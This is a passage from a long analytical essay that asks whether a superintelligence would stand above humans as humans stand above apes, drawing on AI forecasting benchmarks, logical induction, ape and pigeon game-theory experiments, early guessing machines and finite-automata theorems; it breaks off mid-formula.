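If two forecasters are equally accurate but sometimes disagree, the average of their forecasts is always more accurate than either forecaster alone. If they always differ by 10 percentage points, the average has a Brier score 0.0025 lower than theirs. So if people and machines are equally accurate, that is evidence against epistemic efficiency, unless they give nearly the same answers.

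### ForecastBench

ForecastBench continually tests AI forecasters and compares them with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting competitions. Half of its questions come from data series such as share prices. The other half, called market questions, come from prediction markets and forecasting websites, where a crowd has already estimated the event's probability.

According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026, several AI systems are statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The leading system, from Cassi AI, uses several language models to search for information and forecast, then another to review their reasoning. It was the first named system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions. In preliminary results, 17 systems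 ranked above the superforecasters on questions drawn from data series.

The institute warns that the human forecasts date from 2024, so comparing them with new systems requires a statistical adjustment that grows less reliable with time. It plans to collect new human forecasts in autumn 2026. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although teams usually do better than individuals. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the answer, but these points describe the comparison fairly.

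The benchmark now reports accuracy on a scale where always answering 50% scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*. The score is $100(1-\sqrt{B})$, where $B$ is the Brier score adjusted for question difficulty. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) worked out what several kinds of forecaster scored on market questions as of August 2026.

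| Forecaster | Score on market questions |
|---|---|
| Basic language models, not shown the crowd's price | 51.5 |
| Basic language models, shown the price | 68.1 |
| Someone who copies the price shown | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters in 2024 | 75.6 |
| Cassi AI | 76.6 |

The first two rows are the closest ForecastBench has come to testing whether human forecasts improve a machine's. Its staff ran the same models on the same questions, once with the market price from ten days before the forecasts were due and once without it. The price improved the score in 29 of 30 runs, typically by about 16 points. Without it, the models did little better than answering 50% every time, so they were far from efficient relative to the crowd. Even when they were given the price, they did worse than if they had repeated it as their forecast.

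These models lacked the search tools and other aids that the leading systems use, so the result doesn't show what the crowd could add to Cassi's forecasts. A market price also isn't a purely human forecast, because traders on the two best-known prediction markets increasingly use AI, according to The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*.

Dominus also compared 527 entries with the market price. Of these, 442 did significantly worse, and none did reliably better after a correction for the number of tests. The comparison slightly favors the market, because it uses the price on the day the forecasts were due, which was more accurate than the older price that forecasters saw. Cassi and the superforecasters came closest to doing reliably better. Without the correction, each beat the price by more than chance would easily explain, which suggests that the crowd isn't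 efficient relative to either of them.

ForecastBench's results can't show whether superforecasters would improve Cassi's forecasts, because the two never answered the same questions. Relative to the market, Cassi's Brier score is better than the superforecasters' by about 0.0047. If Cassi kept that lead on a shared set of questions, superforecasters could still improve its forecasts as long as the two typically differed by more than about 7 percentage points (the square root of 0.0047).

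Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues tested combining human and machine forecasts in *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (2024). GPT-4 and Claude 2, two language models that are now very old, became 17% to 28% more accurate after seeing the median human forecast, but averaging the human and machine forecasts worked even better.

In July 2026 the Financial Times compared the forecasts of an AI system, the market and superforecasters on American interest-rate decisions since November 2024. According to Good Judgment, the AI did as well as the market, whose prices it relied on heavily, while superforecasters have consistently beaten the market. Before the September 2025 cut, the superforecasters stayed at 100% while the market was in the low 90s and the AI briefly fell below 90%, so moving the AI's forecast towards theirs would have improved it. But the Federal Reserve normally sets rates only eight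 times a year, so the test covers fewer than 20 decisions, and a forecast of 100% gets the best possible score when it is right but a heavy penalty when it is wrong.

### The Metaculus Cup and the Pros

On 5 September 2026, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. The Cup, run by the forecasting website Metaculus, asks a few dozen questions over four months, such as what a barrel of oil will cost. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that AI systems also came second and fifth, with people third and fourth. Jeffrey Liang, a Texan, built the winner in under 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars. In the spring Cup, people took the first two places and an AI came third, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*.

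The Cup is not a very good test of who forecasts better. Luck matters a lot over so few questions, and entrants score more the longer their forecasts have been close to the truth, which rewards answering everything early. *AI forecasting in 2026* gives the example of a bot run by Metaculus that came 33rd in a field of 1,130 humans in the spring Cup, putting it in the top 3%. But only 54 people had answered more than three-quarters of the questions, and the bot also ranked 33rd among them. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, compares such results to exhibition matches.

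Metaculus runs a better-controlled comparison between ten professional forecasters ("Pros") and the ten best bots. Both teams answer the same questions, and the bots can't see the Pros' forecasts. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the bot team's average score per question against the Pros, where zero is a tie.

| Tournament | Bot team's score against the Pros |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
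| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The last two results are too close to zero to show that either team was better. Individually, nine of the ten Pros beat every bot in the spring, but only four did in the summer.

In its analysis of the spring tournament, Metaculus scored many combinations of bots against the Pros. The top bot alone scored −4.51, and teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. Teams of 30 or more did clearly worse because weak forecasters got the same weight as strong ones. The analysis doesn't report a score for any team that combined bots and Pros, although both groups forecast 99 of the same questions.

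A team that averaged the best bots' forecasts with the Pros' would very probably have done better than either group alone. On yes-or-no questions, these scores are based on 100 times the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened, and the average of two forecasts always scores at least as well as the midpoint between their two scores. In the summer, that midpoint was only 0.13 points below the Pros' score. If one group said 60% and the other 70%, the average would score 0.3 points above the midpoint if the event happened and 1.0 above it if it didn't. Disagreements of that size on most questions would easily have put the mixed team ahead of the Pros. The best bots therefore don't seem to be epistemically efficient relative to the Pros, even though they now forecast about as well.

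Even if people can correct a machine's forecast, they may leave it uncorrected because the correction costs more than the error does, as in Grossman and Stiglitz's argument. According to the Hindustan Times, a forecast from superforecasters can cost $10,000 or more and take a week, while one AI company charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes.

People can probably add more on other kinds of question. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (November 2026) discusses conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. The Forecasting Research Institute had tested AI systems on these about a year earlier and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. Its experts thought AI was still behind the best superforecasters on conditional questions, but they were waiting for a new experiment to measure the gap. A forecaster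 at the AI company Mantic told the Hindustan Times that people keep an edge on questions that take years to resolve, though capable AI forecasters haven't existed long enough to test that.

### A reasoner that no trader in a class can exploit

Jensen's definition limits a trader's information but not his thinking time. This matters in mathematics, because anyone who knows the axioms has all the information and lacks only the time to work out what follows from them. In *Logical Induction* (2016), Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley asked how a reasoner should assign probabilities to statements it has not yet proved or refuted.

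Garrabrant and colleagues treat the reasoner's probabilities as prices. Every day, the reasoner sets a price between $0 and $1 for a share in each statement, and the share pays $1 if the statement is true. A trader is a program that decides what to buy and sell based on the prices so far. It exploits the reasoner if the trader's possible losses stay within a fixed limit while its possible gains grow without limit. These possible gains and losses cover every way the open statements could turn out, given what has been proved by then.

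A logical inductor is a reasoner that no polynomial-time trader can exploit. A trader is polynomial-time if the time a computer needs to work out its daily orders grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of days.

The paper shows how to build one:

1. The reasoner works through a list of all the traders in the class, considering more of them each day.
2. It gives each trader a budget, so that none can run up unlimited debts, and adds their orders together.
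3. It searches for prices at which these combined orders could earn almost nothing, however the statements turn out. Roughly, it raises a price while the traders together want to buy and lowers it while they want to sell.

Such prices always exist because the traders' orders have to change smoothly as prices change, without sudden jumps.

One example is a series of statements that a particular digit of pi is a 7, where each digit is too far out for any trader in the class to calculate in time. As far as anyone can tell, a tenth of such digits are 7s. If the reasoner kept its prices at 5 cents, a trader who bought every share would gain an average of 5 cents per share, and its profits would grow forever. The reasoner's prices must therefore approach 10 cents.

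The prices are efficient relative to a class of traders. A trader with enough computing time to calculate each digit could buy the 7s at 10 cents and collect a dollar for each, but it would be outside the class. The true value is always nothing or a dollar, so the 10-cent price is wrong for every digit, but no trader in the class can predict whether it is too high or too low.

The guarantee also applies only in the long run. A trader in the class can make money for a very long time, provided its total winnings stay finite. These winnings resemble the profits in Grossman and Stiglitz's market, because the reasoner improves its prices by losing money to traders who noticed something it missed.

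A logical inductor achieves all this by running every trader it needs to guard against, which takes far more computing time than any one of them uses. It proves that such a reasoner is possible, but it isn't a practical design, and nobody builds AI forecasters this way. An AI forecaster doesn't contain a copy of each superforecaster, so it isn't guaranteed to have already used whatever a superforecaster would notice.

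### Where nobody can do better

No correction can remove the second term in the formula for the Brier score, $q(1-q)$. If the available information can't separate the events in a group any further, the best possible forecast for each is $q$, and all forecasters who give that forecast get the same score.

The economics blog Noahpinion quotes a prediction by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially in teams, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They think chance plays so large a part in these events that people already predict them almost as well as possible. Noahpinion adds that more data may not help much in chaotic systems, where tiny errors in measuring the present soon grow into large errors in predicting the future.

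The bots and Pros may have nearly tied because both had reached that limit, or because the improving bots happened to be level with people at the time. Two forecasters at the limit with the same information would give the same probabilities. In the spring tournament, the Pros outscored the bots on 64% of the questions, and the bots made up most of the difference with bigger wins on the rest. The teams' forecasts therefore differed, so at least one team still had room to improve.

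Ordinary forecasters certainly had room to improve. The Hindustan Times cites research by Barbara Mellers and colleagues (2015), who found that superforecasters could tell which events would happen 300 days ahead as reliably as regular forecasters could 60 days ahead. This comparison measures the gap in days, which a difference in Brier scores doesn't. Such a measure works only over periods in which both sides can predict better than chance. Weather forecasts become no better than chance after about 15 days, so two forecasters asked about the weather 60 days ahead could do no better than quote seasonal averages.

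The limit on forecasting accuracy depends on the information available. Someone who films a coin as it leaves the thumb and calculates its spin may forecast how it lands. But if a child and a superintelligence must forecast a fair coin before the toss, neither can expect to be right more than 50% of the time. Both can expect a Brier score of 0.25, and each is epistemically efficient relative to the other.

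## Apes, people and machines in guessing games

A player can stop an opponent from predicting her choices by letting a fair coin make them. The simplest game in which this works is matching pennies. Two players secretly choose heads or tails, then reveal their choices together. The matcher wins if the choices are the same, and the mismatcher wins if they differ. Each player gains by predicting the other, and neither has to speak or read, so apes, people and machines can all play.

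Suppose the mismatcher tosses a coin every round and the matcher chooses heads with probability $q$. The matcher's chance of winning is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}q + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-q) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

whatever $q$ is. A player who can choose at random therefore secures an even result against any opponent, however clever, though she can't do better than even. If both players choose at random, neither can gain by changing strategy alone. Game theorists call such a pair of strategies a Nash equilibrium, and this game has only one.

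An opponent can exploit a player who doesn't choose at random. Suppose Fay repeats her previous choice 60% of the time. If Gus is the matcher and notices this, he can win about 60 rounds in 100 by playing whatever she played last. Someone who only counted Fay's heads and tails would miss the pattern, because in the long run she still plays heads half the time.

Fay loses only if her opponent finds her pattern. Against someone who always plays heads, she would break even. Once Gus starts copying her last choice, he has a pattern too, and if Fay notices it, she can win every round by switching each time. The score therefore depends on how regular each player's choices are and how well each player finds the other's patterns.

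### Chimpanzees and people in the same games

In *Chimpanzee choice rates in competitive games match equilibrium game theory predictions* (Martin, Bhui and colleagues, 2014), chimpanzees at Kyoto University's Primate Research Institute played three versions of the game. Two animals sat at touch screens and each pressed left or right. The winner got food, and each saw what the other had chosen. They had to learn the rewards by playing.

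In the first version, every win was worth the same. In the other two, the matcher earned more for a match on the left than for one on the right. The researchers' equilibria imply that a left match earned three times as much in the second version and four times as much in the third, which they call the Inspection Game. That game resembles a contest between a guard who wants to be where the intruder is and an intruder who wants to be somewhere else.

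Surprisingly, in the equilibrium of the third game, the player whose rewards have changed plays as before and the other player changes. Say the matcher gets four pieces of food for a match on the left and one for a match on the right. If the mismatcher chose each side half the time, the matcher could always press left and earn an average of two pieces per round. The mismatcher should therefore go right more often. When she goes right 80% of the time, the matcher earns $0.2 \times 4 = 0.8$ pieces by pressing left and $0.8 \times 1 = 0.8$ by pressing right, so he gains nothing by favouring either side. He should still choose each side half the time, because her rewards are the same on both.

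The chimpanzees did almost exactly this. As matchers, they chose each side about half the time, and as mismatchers they shifted to the right.

| Game | Mismatcher's share of right choices at equilibrium | Chimpanzees' share |
|---|---|---|
| Equal rewards | 50% | 50% |
| Left match worth three times as much | 75% | 73% |
| Left match worth four times as much | 80% | 79% |

Two groups of people played the third game, one in Japan and one in Bossou, a village in Guinea. Their choices were 13.5 percentage points away from equilibrium on average, compared with 2 points for the chimpanzees. The chimpanzees played many more rounds, but they were still closer to equilibrium when Martin and colleagues counted only their first 400, the number the people played.

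*Looking for the best strategy?* (2014), a news report on the study, makes clear that chimpanzees played only chimpanzees and people played only people. It also says that the chimpanzees consistently outperformed people, which can only mean that the chimpanzees played closer to equilibrium, since every round has one winner and one loser whichever species is playing. Some accounts wrongly describe the study as a contest between the species. Tenofsky, in *Chimpanzee Game Theory*, writes that "It was chimpanzees versus humans" and that the chimpanzees won easily.

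We therefore have to infer how the two species would fare against each other. If a human matcher chose left 63.5% of the time, which is 13.5 points from equilibrium and the average human distance, an opponent who always pressed right would win 63.5% of the rounds. The same tactic would win only 52% against a chimpanzee who was 2 points away. But a chimpanzee might not notice the human's preference, and a person might find a pattern in the order of the chimpanzee's choices.

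The chimpanzees' choices probably did follow a pattern that an opponent who knew it could use against them, just as Gus used Fay's habit. Martin and colleagues fitted a model in which players adjust to their opponent's recent choices, and it predicted the chimpanzees' choices better than the people's. The chimpanzees also adjusted more strongly, but the evidence for this is modest. The analysis left out a quarter of the chimpanzee sessions, in which an animal pressed one side nearly all the time, and chance alone would produce a difference this large about once in 25 attempts.

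### Why were the chimpanzees closer to equilibrium?

Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest that, as humans evolved, they lost some skill at perceiving and remembering patterns to make room for language. Chimpanzees would have kept this skill, and they practise it throughout life in wrestling, chasing and contests over rank. They also responded faster than people, in about 660 milliseconds compared with 900. The theory could explain this difference, but the chimpanzees' years of experience with touch screens could also explain it, and more simply.

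Differences between the experiments could also explain the result. The chimpanzees played for food in pairs of mother and offspring, while the human pairs were strangers. The researchers reply that kinship should have made the chimpanzees less competitive and moved them away from equilibrium. The people in Japan had no money at stake and those in Bossou were highly motivated, but both groups played similarly. Earlier experiments with people had also found similar distances from equilibrium.

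In *Like chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes), pigeons (Columba livia domestica) match and Nash equilibrate* (Hachiga, Schwartz and colleagues, 2023), pairs of pigeons played the same games and also reached equilibrium. This result is harder to reconcile with a special skill in chimpanzees. A simple habit of moving towards whichever side has been giving more reward might be enough for both species. That wouldn't explain why people don't do the same, but distance from equilibrium is a poor measure of intelligence, because it would rank pigeons above people.

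### Primates against programs

A better way to compare species that haven't played each other is to give them a common opponent. Devaine, San-Galli and colleagues (2017), in *Reading wild minds*, tested 39 animals from seven species, including lemurs, macaques, mangabeys, orangutans, gorillas and chimpanzees. A keeper whom the animal knew hid a piece of fruit in one hand, and the animal got the fruit if it picked the right hand. A program decided which hand the keeper used. Each session had 60 rounds against one of three programs:

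- The first followed a fixed, irregular sequence that favoured one hand 65% of the time.
- The second, called 0-ToM, tracked how often the animal had recently picked each hand and hid the fruit in the hand it expected the animal to avoid.
- The third, 1-ToM, modelled the animal as a player who tracked the keeper's hands in the same way. It worked out where such a player would look, then used the other hand.

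ToM stands for theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe or want. To see how the last two programs differ, suppose an animal has recently picked the right hand more often, although the fruit has mostly been in the left. 0-ToM predicts that the animal will pick right again, so it hides the fruit in the left hand. 1-ToM predicts that the animal now expects the fruit in the left hand, so it hides it in the right.

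On average, the animals won well over half the rounds against the first program, so they understood the basic game. They won less than half against each of the other two, although choosing at random would have won about half. In an earlier study by members of the same team, human adults beat both 0-ToM and 1-ToM. The adults' choices suggested that most reasoned at least as deeply as 1-ToM.

People beat the programs, and the programs beat the apes. People would probably beat the apes too, but results can be intransitive, as they were with KataGo and its attacker. The games with the apes did not test people against apes, because the keepers only followed instructions.

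The score was also misleading because species with larger brains did worse overall. Devaine and colleagues fitted ten models of learning to the order of the animals' choices. For the great apes, which have the largest brains of the species tested, the best model was of a player that learns how its choices influence a cooperative partner. The choices of lemurs and monkeys better fitted simpler habits, such as repeating a winning choice and changing a losing one.

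If the keeper is trying to feed you, it makes sense to keep choosing the same hand so that he knows where to put the fruit. These keepers fed the animals every day, so an ape could easily have taken the game this way. But a player who always chooses the same hand is easy for 0-ToM to beat. The apes may therefore have lost partly because they had a more sophisticated but mistaken idea of the keeper.

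Devaine and colleagues estimate an 81% probability that chimpanzees modelled their partner in some way, compared with 25% for mangabeys. Across the seven species, this probability rose with brain volume but not with social group size. With only about five animals per species, one animal could change a species' estimate a lot. One orangutan with signs of Down syndrome had an estimated probability of zero, and leaving her out raised the orangutan figure to 51%.

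The losses to 0-ToM do not necessarily contradict the chimpanzees' nearly perfect play in Kyoto. Martin and colleagues measured how often the chimpanzees chose each side, while the programs searched for habits that might last only a few rounds. Two chimpanzees who both react strongly to recent events could keep each other's totals close to equilibrium and still lose to an opponent designed to exploit those reactions. The Kyoto chimpanzees also had far more practice, and they played for food against another chimpanzee rather than against the person who normally fed them.

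### What apes can predict about people

Outside these games, apes can predict some of what people will do. *Social cognition and metacognition in great apes* describes an experiment in which a person sat on a stool feeding a chimpanzee, with a second bucket of food a few metres away. When the person stood up and turned towards the second bucket, the chimpanzee usually ran there first. In some trials, a walkie-talkie had just sounded or someone had thrown the person a clipboard that fell short, which gave him another reason to go that way. The chimpanzees stayed where they were for longer in these trials, although the person's movements were the same. They seem to have predicted where he was going from his likely goal.

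A harder test is whether apes can predict what someone will do because of a false belief. The belief has to be false because an ape could use its own knowledge of where an object is to predict where someone with a true belief will look. Typically, a person sees someone hide an object and then leaves, and someone moves the object while he is gone.

For years, chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans gave no reliable sign of passing false-belief tests. Then Christopher Krupenye and colleagues (2016) used a method designed for infants, which records where the viewer looks before the person they are watching acts. The apes passed, according to *Apes perform like infants in false-belief tasks* (Bugnyar, 2017).

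*When shapes are more than shapes* describes a test of this kind by Kano and colleagues. A figure resembling an ape hid an object under one of two boxes while a person watched, then moved it to the other box after the person left. When the person came back, the apes looked mainly at the first box, where he would expect the object. Kano was also on Krupenye's team, so this is not independent confirmation. *Great apes distinguish true from false beliefs in an interactive helping task* supports the finding with a different method, in which the apes had to help a person instead of watching.

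Psychologists still disagree about whether apes understand beliefs or use a simpler rule, such as expecting people to return to where they last saw something. As with Centaur, the accuracy of the predictions matters more for measuring a gap than how they are made. The bigger limitation is that the ape only has to choose between two boxes, in a situation simple enough for both the ape and the person to understand. Nobody has shown that an ape can predict a person's next move in a task that only the person understands.

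These tests also show that an ape can predict the direction of a human error. An ape that saw the object move knows that the person will look in the wrong box, so the person is not epistemically efficient relative to the ape on that question. The person's greater intelligence can't make up for not having seen the object move.

### Where animals do better than people

Animals can also help people perform better. A police officer with a sniffer dog can find drugs in a suitcase that she would have let through on her own. This is complementarity, because the team does better than the officer alone and the dog couldn't run the search without her. But the dog supplies a sense of smell, while the officer decides where to search and what to do when the dog signals. If an electronic sensor did the dog's job equally well, nobody would conclude that the sensor was partly as intelligent as the officer.

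The best-known claim that an ape has a mental advantage over people concerns Ayumu, a chimpanzee in Kyoto. In one test, nine numerals appear on a screen. As soon as the player touches the lowest, white squares cover the rest, and the player has to remember where the numerals were and touch those places in ascending order. According to Martin and colleagues, Ayumu could do this with over 80% accuracy at age five and a half, and took only 670 milliseconds on average to touch the first numeral. They write that no human has been shown to match both his speed and accuracy.

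Researchers disagree about how much of this is due to practice. In an easier test, five numerals appear for 210 milliseconds before the squares cover them, and Martin and colleagues accept that trained people can do about as well as Ayumu. An experienced chimpanzee's lead over people who are new to the test is therefore weak evidence of a difference between the species. Ayumu still leads on the harder test, but the size of his lead is uncertain until people have practised as much as he has.

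*Sequence Order in the Range 1 to 19 by Chimpanzees* shows that individuals differ in more than practice. Players touched four numerals in order, each with one or two digits. Ayumu and another chimpanzee, Cleo, took about 700 milliseconds to respond in every condition. Untrained human adults took about 1,000 milliseconds when all the numerals had one digit and about 1,500 when all had two. Two other chimpanzees, Ai and Pal, showed a pattern similar to the humans'. The study compared only four chimpanzees with five people, and the individual differences are too large to say much about either species. A fair test of the claim about Ayumu would compare him with the best person who had trained for the task, not with an average person.

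Ayumu's results also come from separate test scores, so they are not a relational measure. A relational test might flash the numerals and let a person copy Ayumu's choices, to see whether his help improved the person's score. If it did, his contribution would be closer to a mental skill than the dog's is, but still narrow.

### Machines that guessed

In the early 1950s, two engineers at Bell Laboratories built machines to play matching pennies against their colleagues. David Hagelbarger built the first, and Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, then built a simpler one with about half as many relays (electrical switches). LiteratePrograms' *Mind reading machine (AWK)* quotes Shannon as saying that his machine was closer to "Poe's method of play than von Neumann's". In a story by Edgar Allan Poe, a character wins by working out what his opponents are thinking, while in the mathematician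 John von Neumann's theory, players should choose at random.

*On Hagelbarger's and Shannon's matching pennies playing machines* (Breazu, Volovici and colleagues, 2020) explains how both machines worked. Shannon's machine sorted every round into one of eight situations, according to whether the opponent won or lost the round before last, whether he then repeated or changed his choice, and whether he won or lost the last round. For each situation, it stored what the opponent had done next on the last two occasions. If he had done the same thing both times, the machine predicted that he would do it again. Otherwise it chose at random.

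For example, suppose a player wins with heads, repeats heads and loses. If he changed his choice the last two times this happened, the machine predicts tails. When the machine has found no pattern, it chooses at random, so an opponent can't exploit it in those situations.

Hagelbarger's machine used the same kind of situations, defined from its own side. In each, it kept a running count of whether repeating or changing its own choice would have won. How strictly it followed the count depended on its recent results in that situation.

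Shannon and Hagelbarger connected the two machines and let them play several thousand rounds. Shannon's won by a ratio of about 55 to 45. Breazu and colleagues repeated the contest in software, and Shannon's machine won all ten matches of 200 rounds, by an average of 112.8 to 87.2. Hagelbarger's machine was ahead in three of the matches after 50 rounds, because neither machine had enough data yet to predict well.

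The researchers also wrote a program that looked for repeated sequences of any length instead of just the last couple of rounds. It beat both older machines in every 200-round match. They say all three machines usually beat people, but they give no figures and call for a proper test with more games. *Beating humans in a penny-matching game by leveraging cognitive hierarchy theory* (2019) describes a newer program for the same game that keeps updating a model of how its human opponent makes decisions.

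The 1950s machines could only guess pennies. Their success against people shows how hard people find it to be random, but it is almost no evidence of how the machines compare with people at anything else.

### How much larger must a player be to win?

Winning by prediction is much harder against an opponent that randomises well. In theory, one can say how much larger than its opponent a player must be to do it. *Repeated Games with Finite Automata* (Ben-Porath, 1991; journal version 1993) treats each player as an automaton and measures its size by the number of states it needs. An automaton is a machine with a fixed number of states. Its current state determines its next move, and the opponent's move helps determine the next state. A player who alternates between heads and tails forever needs only two states.

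In Ben-Porath's model, each player picks an automaton before an endless series of rounds, and may pick it at random so that the opponent doesn't know which one it is facing. Suppose the smaller player has $n$ states and the larger has $m$. Ben-Porath proved that the larger player's advantage disappears as $n$ grows, provided that

$$\frac{\ln m}{n} \to 0$$

This condition holds if $m$ is any fixed power of $n$, such as $n^2$ or $n^{10}$. In matching pennies, such a player can win only slightly more than half the rounds, even though it may be far larger than its opponent.

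The smaller player can defend itself by tossing a coin $n$ times in advance and playing the recorded results over and over. Suppose $n$ is 1,000 and the larger player has a million states. An opponent that memorised the sequence could win every round after the first thousand, but it would need 1,000 bits of memory. The larger player's million states give it only about 20 bits, because $2^{20}$ is about a million.

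The larger player could still get lucky if one of its states happened to start a series of guesses that matched the sequence well. For any one starting state, the chance of guessing at least 600 of the 1,000 moves correctly is below one in 400 million. With a million starting states, the chance that any of them does this well is below one in 400. The larger player will therefore almost certainly win less than 60% of the rounds, however long the game lasts. As both players get more states, with $m = n^2$, this limit approaches 50%.

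Makarov (2020), in *Playing odds and evens with finite automata*, proved that a player needs roughly $2^n$ states to win nearly every round against any opponent with $n$ states, and that somewhat more are enough. His player tries one theory of the opponent after another, moving to the next whenever it loses.

There are about $10^{24}$ automata with ten states, but a player who intends to keep winning needs at most about 20,000 theories to cover them. This is because the player only needs to know what the opponent does while the opponent keeps losing.

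Knowing the opponent makes a much larger difference. Makarov also considers a player who knows everything about the other automaton except its starting state. Such a player needs at most $n^2$ states to win.

| Opponent's states | Enough if only its starting state is unknown | Needed, roughly, if everything is unknown |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 20 | 400 | 1 million |
| 100 | 10,000 | $10^{30}$ |

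The change from failure to success is gradual. *Complexity and Effective Prediction* (Neyman and Spencer, 2008) showed that a player with $1.999^n$ states can still predict nearly all the moves of an opponent with $n$ states, even though $1.999^n$ is far less than $2^n$ when $n$ is large.

### Reading a gap from a guessing game

Ben-Porath's theorem means that the score can be close even when the gap between the players is enormous. The player with a million states in the example is a thousand times larger than its opponent, but someone who saw only the results might think they were nearly equal. In chess, the score saturates once the stronger player always wins, but here it can stay close to even until one side becomes exponentially larger.

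A heavy defeat doesn't show that the gap is enormous either, because the theorem assumes that the smaller player randomises as well as it can. Fay could lose 60% of her rounds to an opponent who remembers a single choice. Shannon's machine remembered two choices in each of eight situations, which, together with the previous move, gave it about a million possible states. Hagelbarger's machine had a larger memory, with about six trillion possible states, but lost to Shannon's. (Both machines also made random choices during play, which Ben-Porath's automata don't.) The number of states limits how well a player could predict, but it doesn't measure how well the player uses them.

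The length of the contest matters too, because the theorems describe what happens in the long run. A player with unlimited memory could list every automaton with ten states and always guess the move that most of those still on the list would make. Each wrong guess would rule out at least half of the remaining automata. Starting from $10^{24}$ automata, the player could lose at most 79 rounds before it could win all the rest. A session against Devaine's programs lasted only 60 rounds, so even this player might not have had time to work out an unfamiliar opponent. The programs beat the apes within that time because they started with a good assumption about what kind of habit to look for.

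## Whether the two gaps can be compared

Anyone who says a superintelligence would stand above humans as humans stand above apes is comparing two gaps. To check this, researchers would want to measure the same relation across both gaps. The table shows how far they have got. "Measured" means somebody has tested the relation in at least one domain, and "inferred" means it follows from other evidence. "True by definition" means a system without the property would not count as a superintelligence.

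| Relation | Humans over apes | Present AI over humans | Superintelligence over humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction of the stronger party's choices | Measured: apes anticipate which of two places a person will go to | Measured: grandmasters found 25% of AlphaZero's moves in specially selected puzzles | Inferred: people could not foresee every choice in a rich domain |
| Improvement on its choices | Inferred: apes could seldom improve a human plan | Measured: amateurs can save games that KataGo would lose, but people usually make a better AI's results worse | True by definition, if it must be efficient |
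| Correction of its estimates | Measured: apes that saw an object move expect an absent person to look in the wrong place | Measured for older language models, inferred for the best forecasting bots | True by definition, if it must be efficient |
| Winning | Inferred: people beat programs that beat apes | Measured: chess programs beat everyone from a level start | True by definition in most games of skill, inferred elsewhere |
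| Handicap | Inferred: some handicap would make most contests even, but its size is unknown | Measured roughly: a knight, for a player rated 2600 in a slow game | Inferred: some handicap would work in chess, but its size is unknown |

Only the column for present AI has a measurement in every row. The last column has none, because there is no superintelligence to test. No row has a number for both gaps, so their ratio can't be calculated.

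Both measurements in the ape column record apes succeeding in situations simple enough for them to follow. Nobody has tested whether a chimpanzee can improve a railway timetable. Obviously it can't, but that is an inference and doesn't provide a number.

The last column uses two different definitions of superintelligence. If a superintelligence is far more capable than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, it will win most games in which skill can decide the result, but it might still have weaknesses like KataGo's that people could correct. If it is efficient relative to humans, people can't correct it, but that alone doesn't make it win at a game like snakes and ladders, where chance decides the result.

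The handicap in the last column follows from the rules of chess. A player who starts with only a king cannot give checkmate, so it cannot win however intelligent it is. The games would become roughly even somewhere between a lone king and a full set of pieces. Against a strong opponent, that point might be close to today's knight odds or far beyond them.

### What follows from the definitions

One argument would settle the comparison without any experiment:

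1. A superintelligence is efficient relative to all of humanity in every domain.
2. Humans are not efficient relative to apes in every domain.
3. So a superintelligence stands in a stronger relation to humans than humans do to apes.

The first premise is stronger than the usual definition. Arbital infers superintelligence from efficiency, but the argument depends on the reverse, that superintelligence implies efficiency. Reserving the word "superintelligence" for efficient systems would make the premise true, but fewer systems would then qualify.

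The evidence for the second premise is that an ape that saw an object move can predict where a person who didn't see it move will look. But a superintelligence that hadn't seen the object move would also look in the wrong place, and a child who had seen it move could predict that. If a prediction counts even when it depends on having more information, the first premise is false, and if it doesn't count, the ape's success doesn't support the second premise.

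The comparison also depends on which resources people may use. The chimpanzee Ayumu remembers briefly flashed numerals faster than any person has been shown to, so perhaps he could correct an unaided person's answers. A person with a camera would not need his corrections. If "humans" means humans with all their tools, they may be close to efficient relative to apes in every domain where both sides have the same information. In that case, the argument establishes little difference between the two relations.

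Even if both premises hold, the conclusion only ranks the two gaps, and only by the range of domains in which the weaker party can't help. In an invented example, humans lead apes by ten units in 99 domains and trail them by one unit in the hundredth, while a machine leads humans by one unit in all 100. By the definition, the machine has the stronger relation, because humans can't improve on the machine in any domain. But the gap between humans and apes is ten times as large in 99 of the domains.

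The argument also doesn't show that such a machine is possible. If we define a master key as a key that opens every lock in the world, it follows that a master key opens the vault of the Bank of England, but not that a locksmith could make one.

Evidence that a superintelligence is possible has to come from elsewhere. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to a chapter of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, lists some of Bostrom's reasons. Electronic components can work about ten million times faster than neurons, and people can copy and edit software. These are good reasons to expect machines that think faster or in larger numbers, but they are less direct evidence that a machine would make no mistakes that a human could find.

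The guide distinguishes such speed and numbers from "quality" superintelligence, which could do intellectual tasks that humans can't do in practice. It explains this third form by analogy with the difference between humans and other animals. The analogy is a reasonable way to convey the idea, but using it this way isn't evidence that the two gaps are alike.

A definition can include a size. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which forecasts AI progress, requires the gap between a superintelligence and the best humans to be twice the gap between the best humans and the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks. It converts performance into standard deviations by imagining an unlimited supply of similar people and asking what share of them would do worse than the AI. If $s$ is the number of standard deviations above the median that corresponds to this share on a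 normal curve, then

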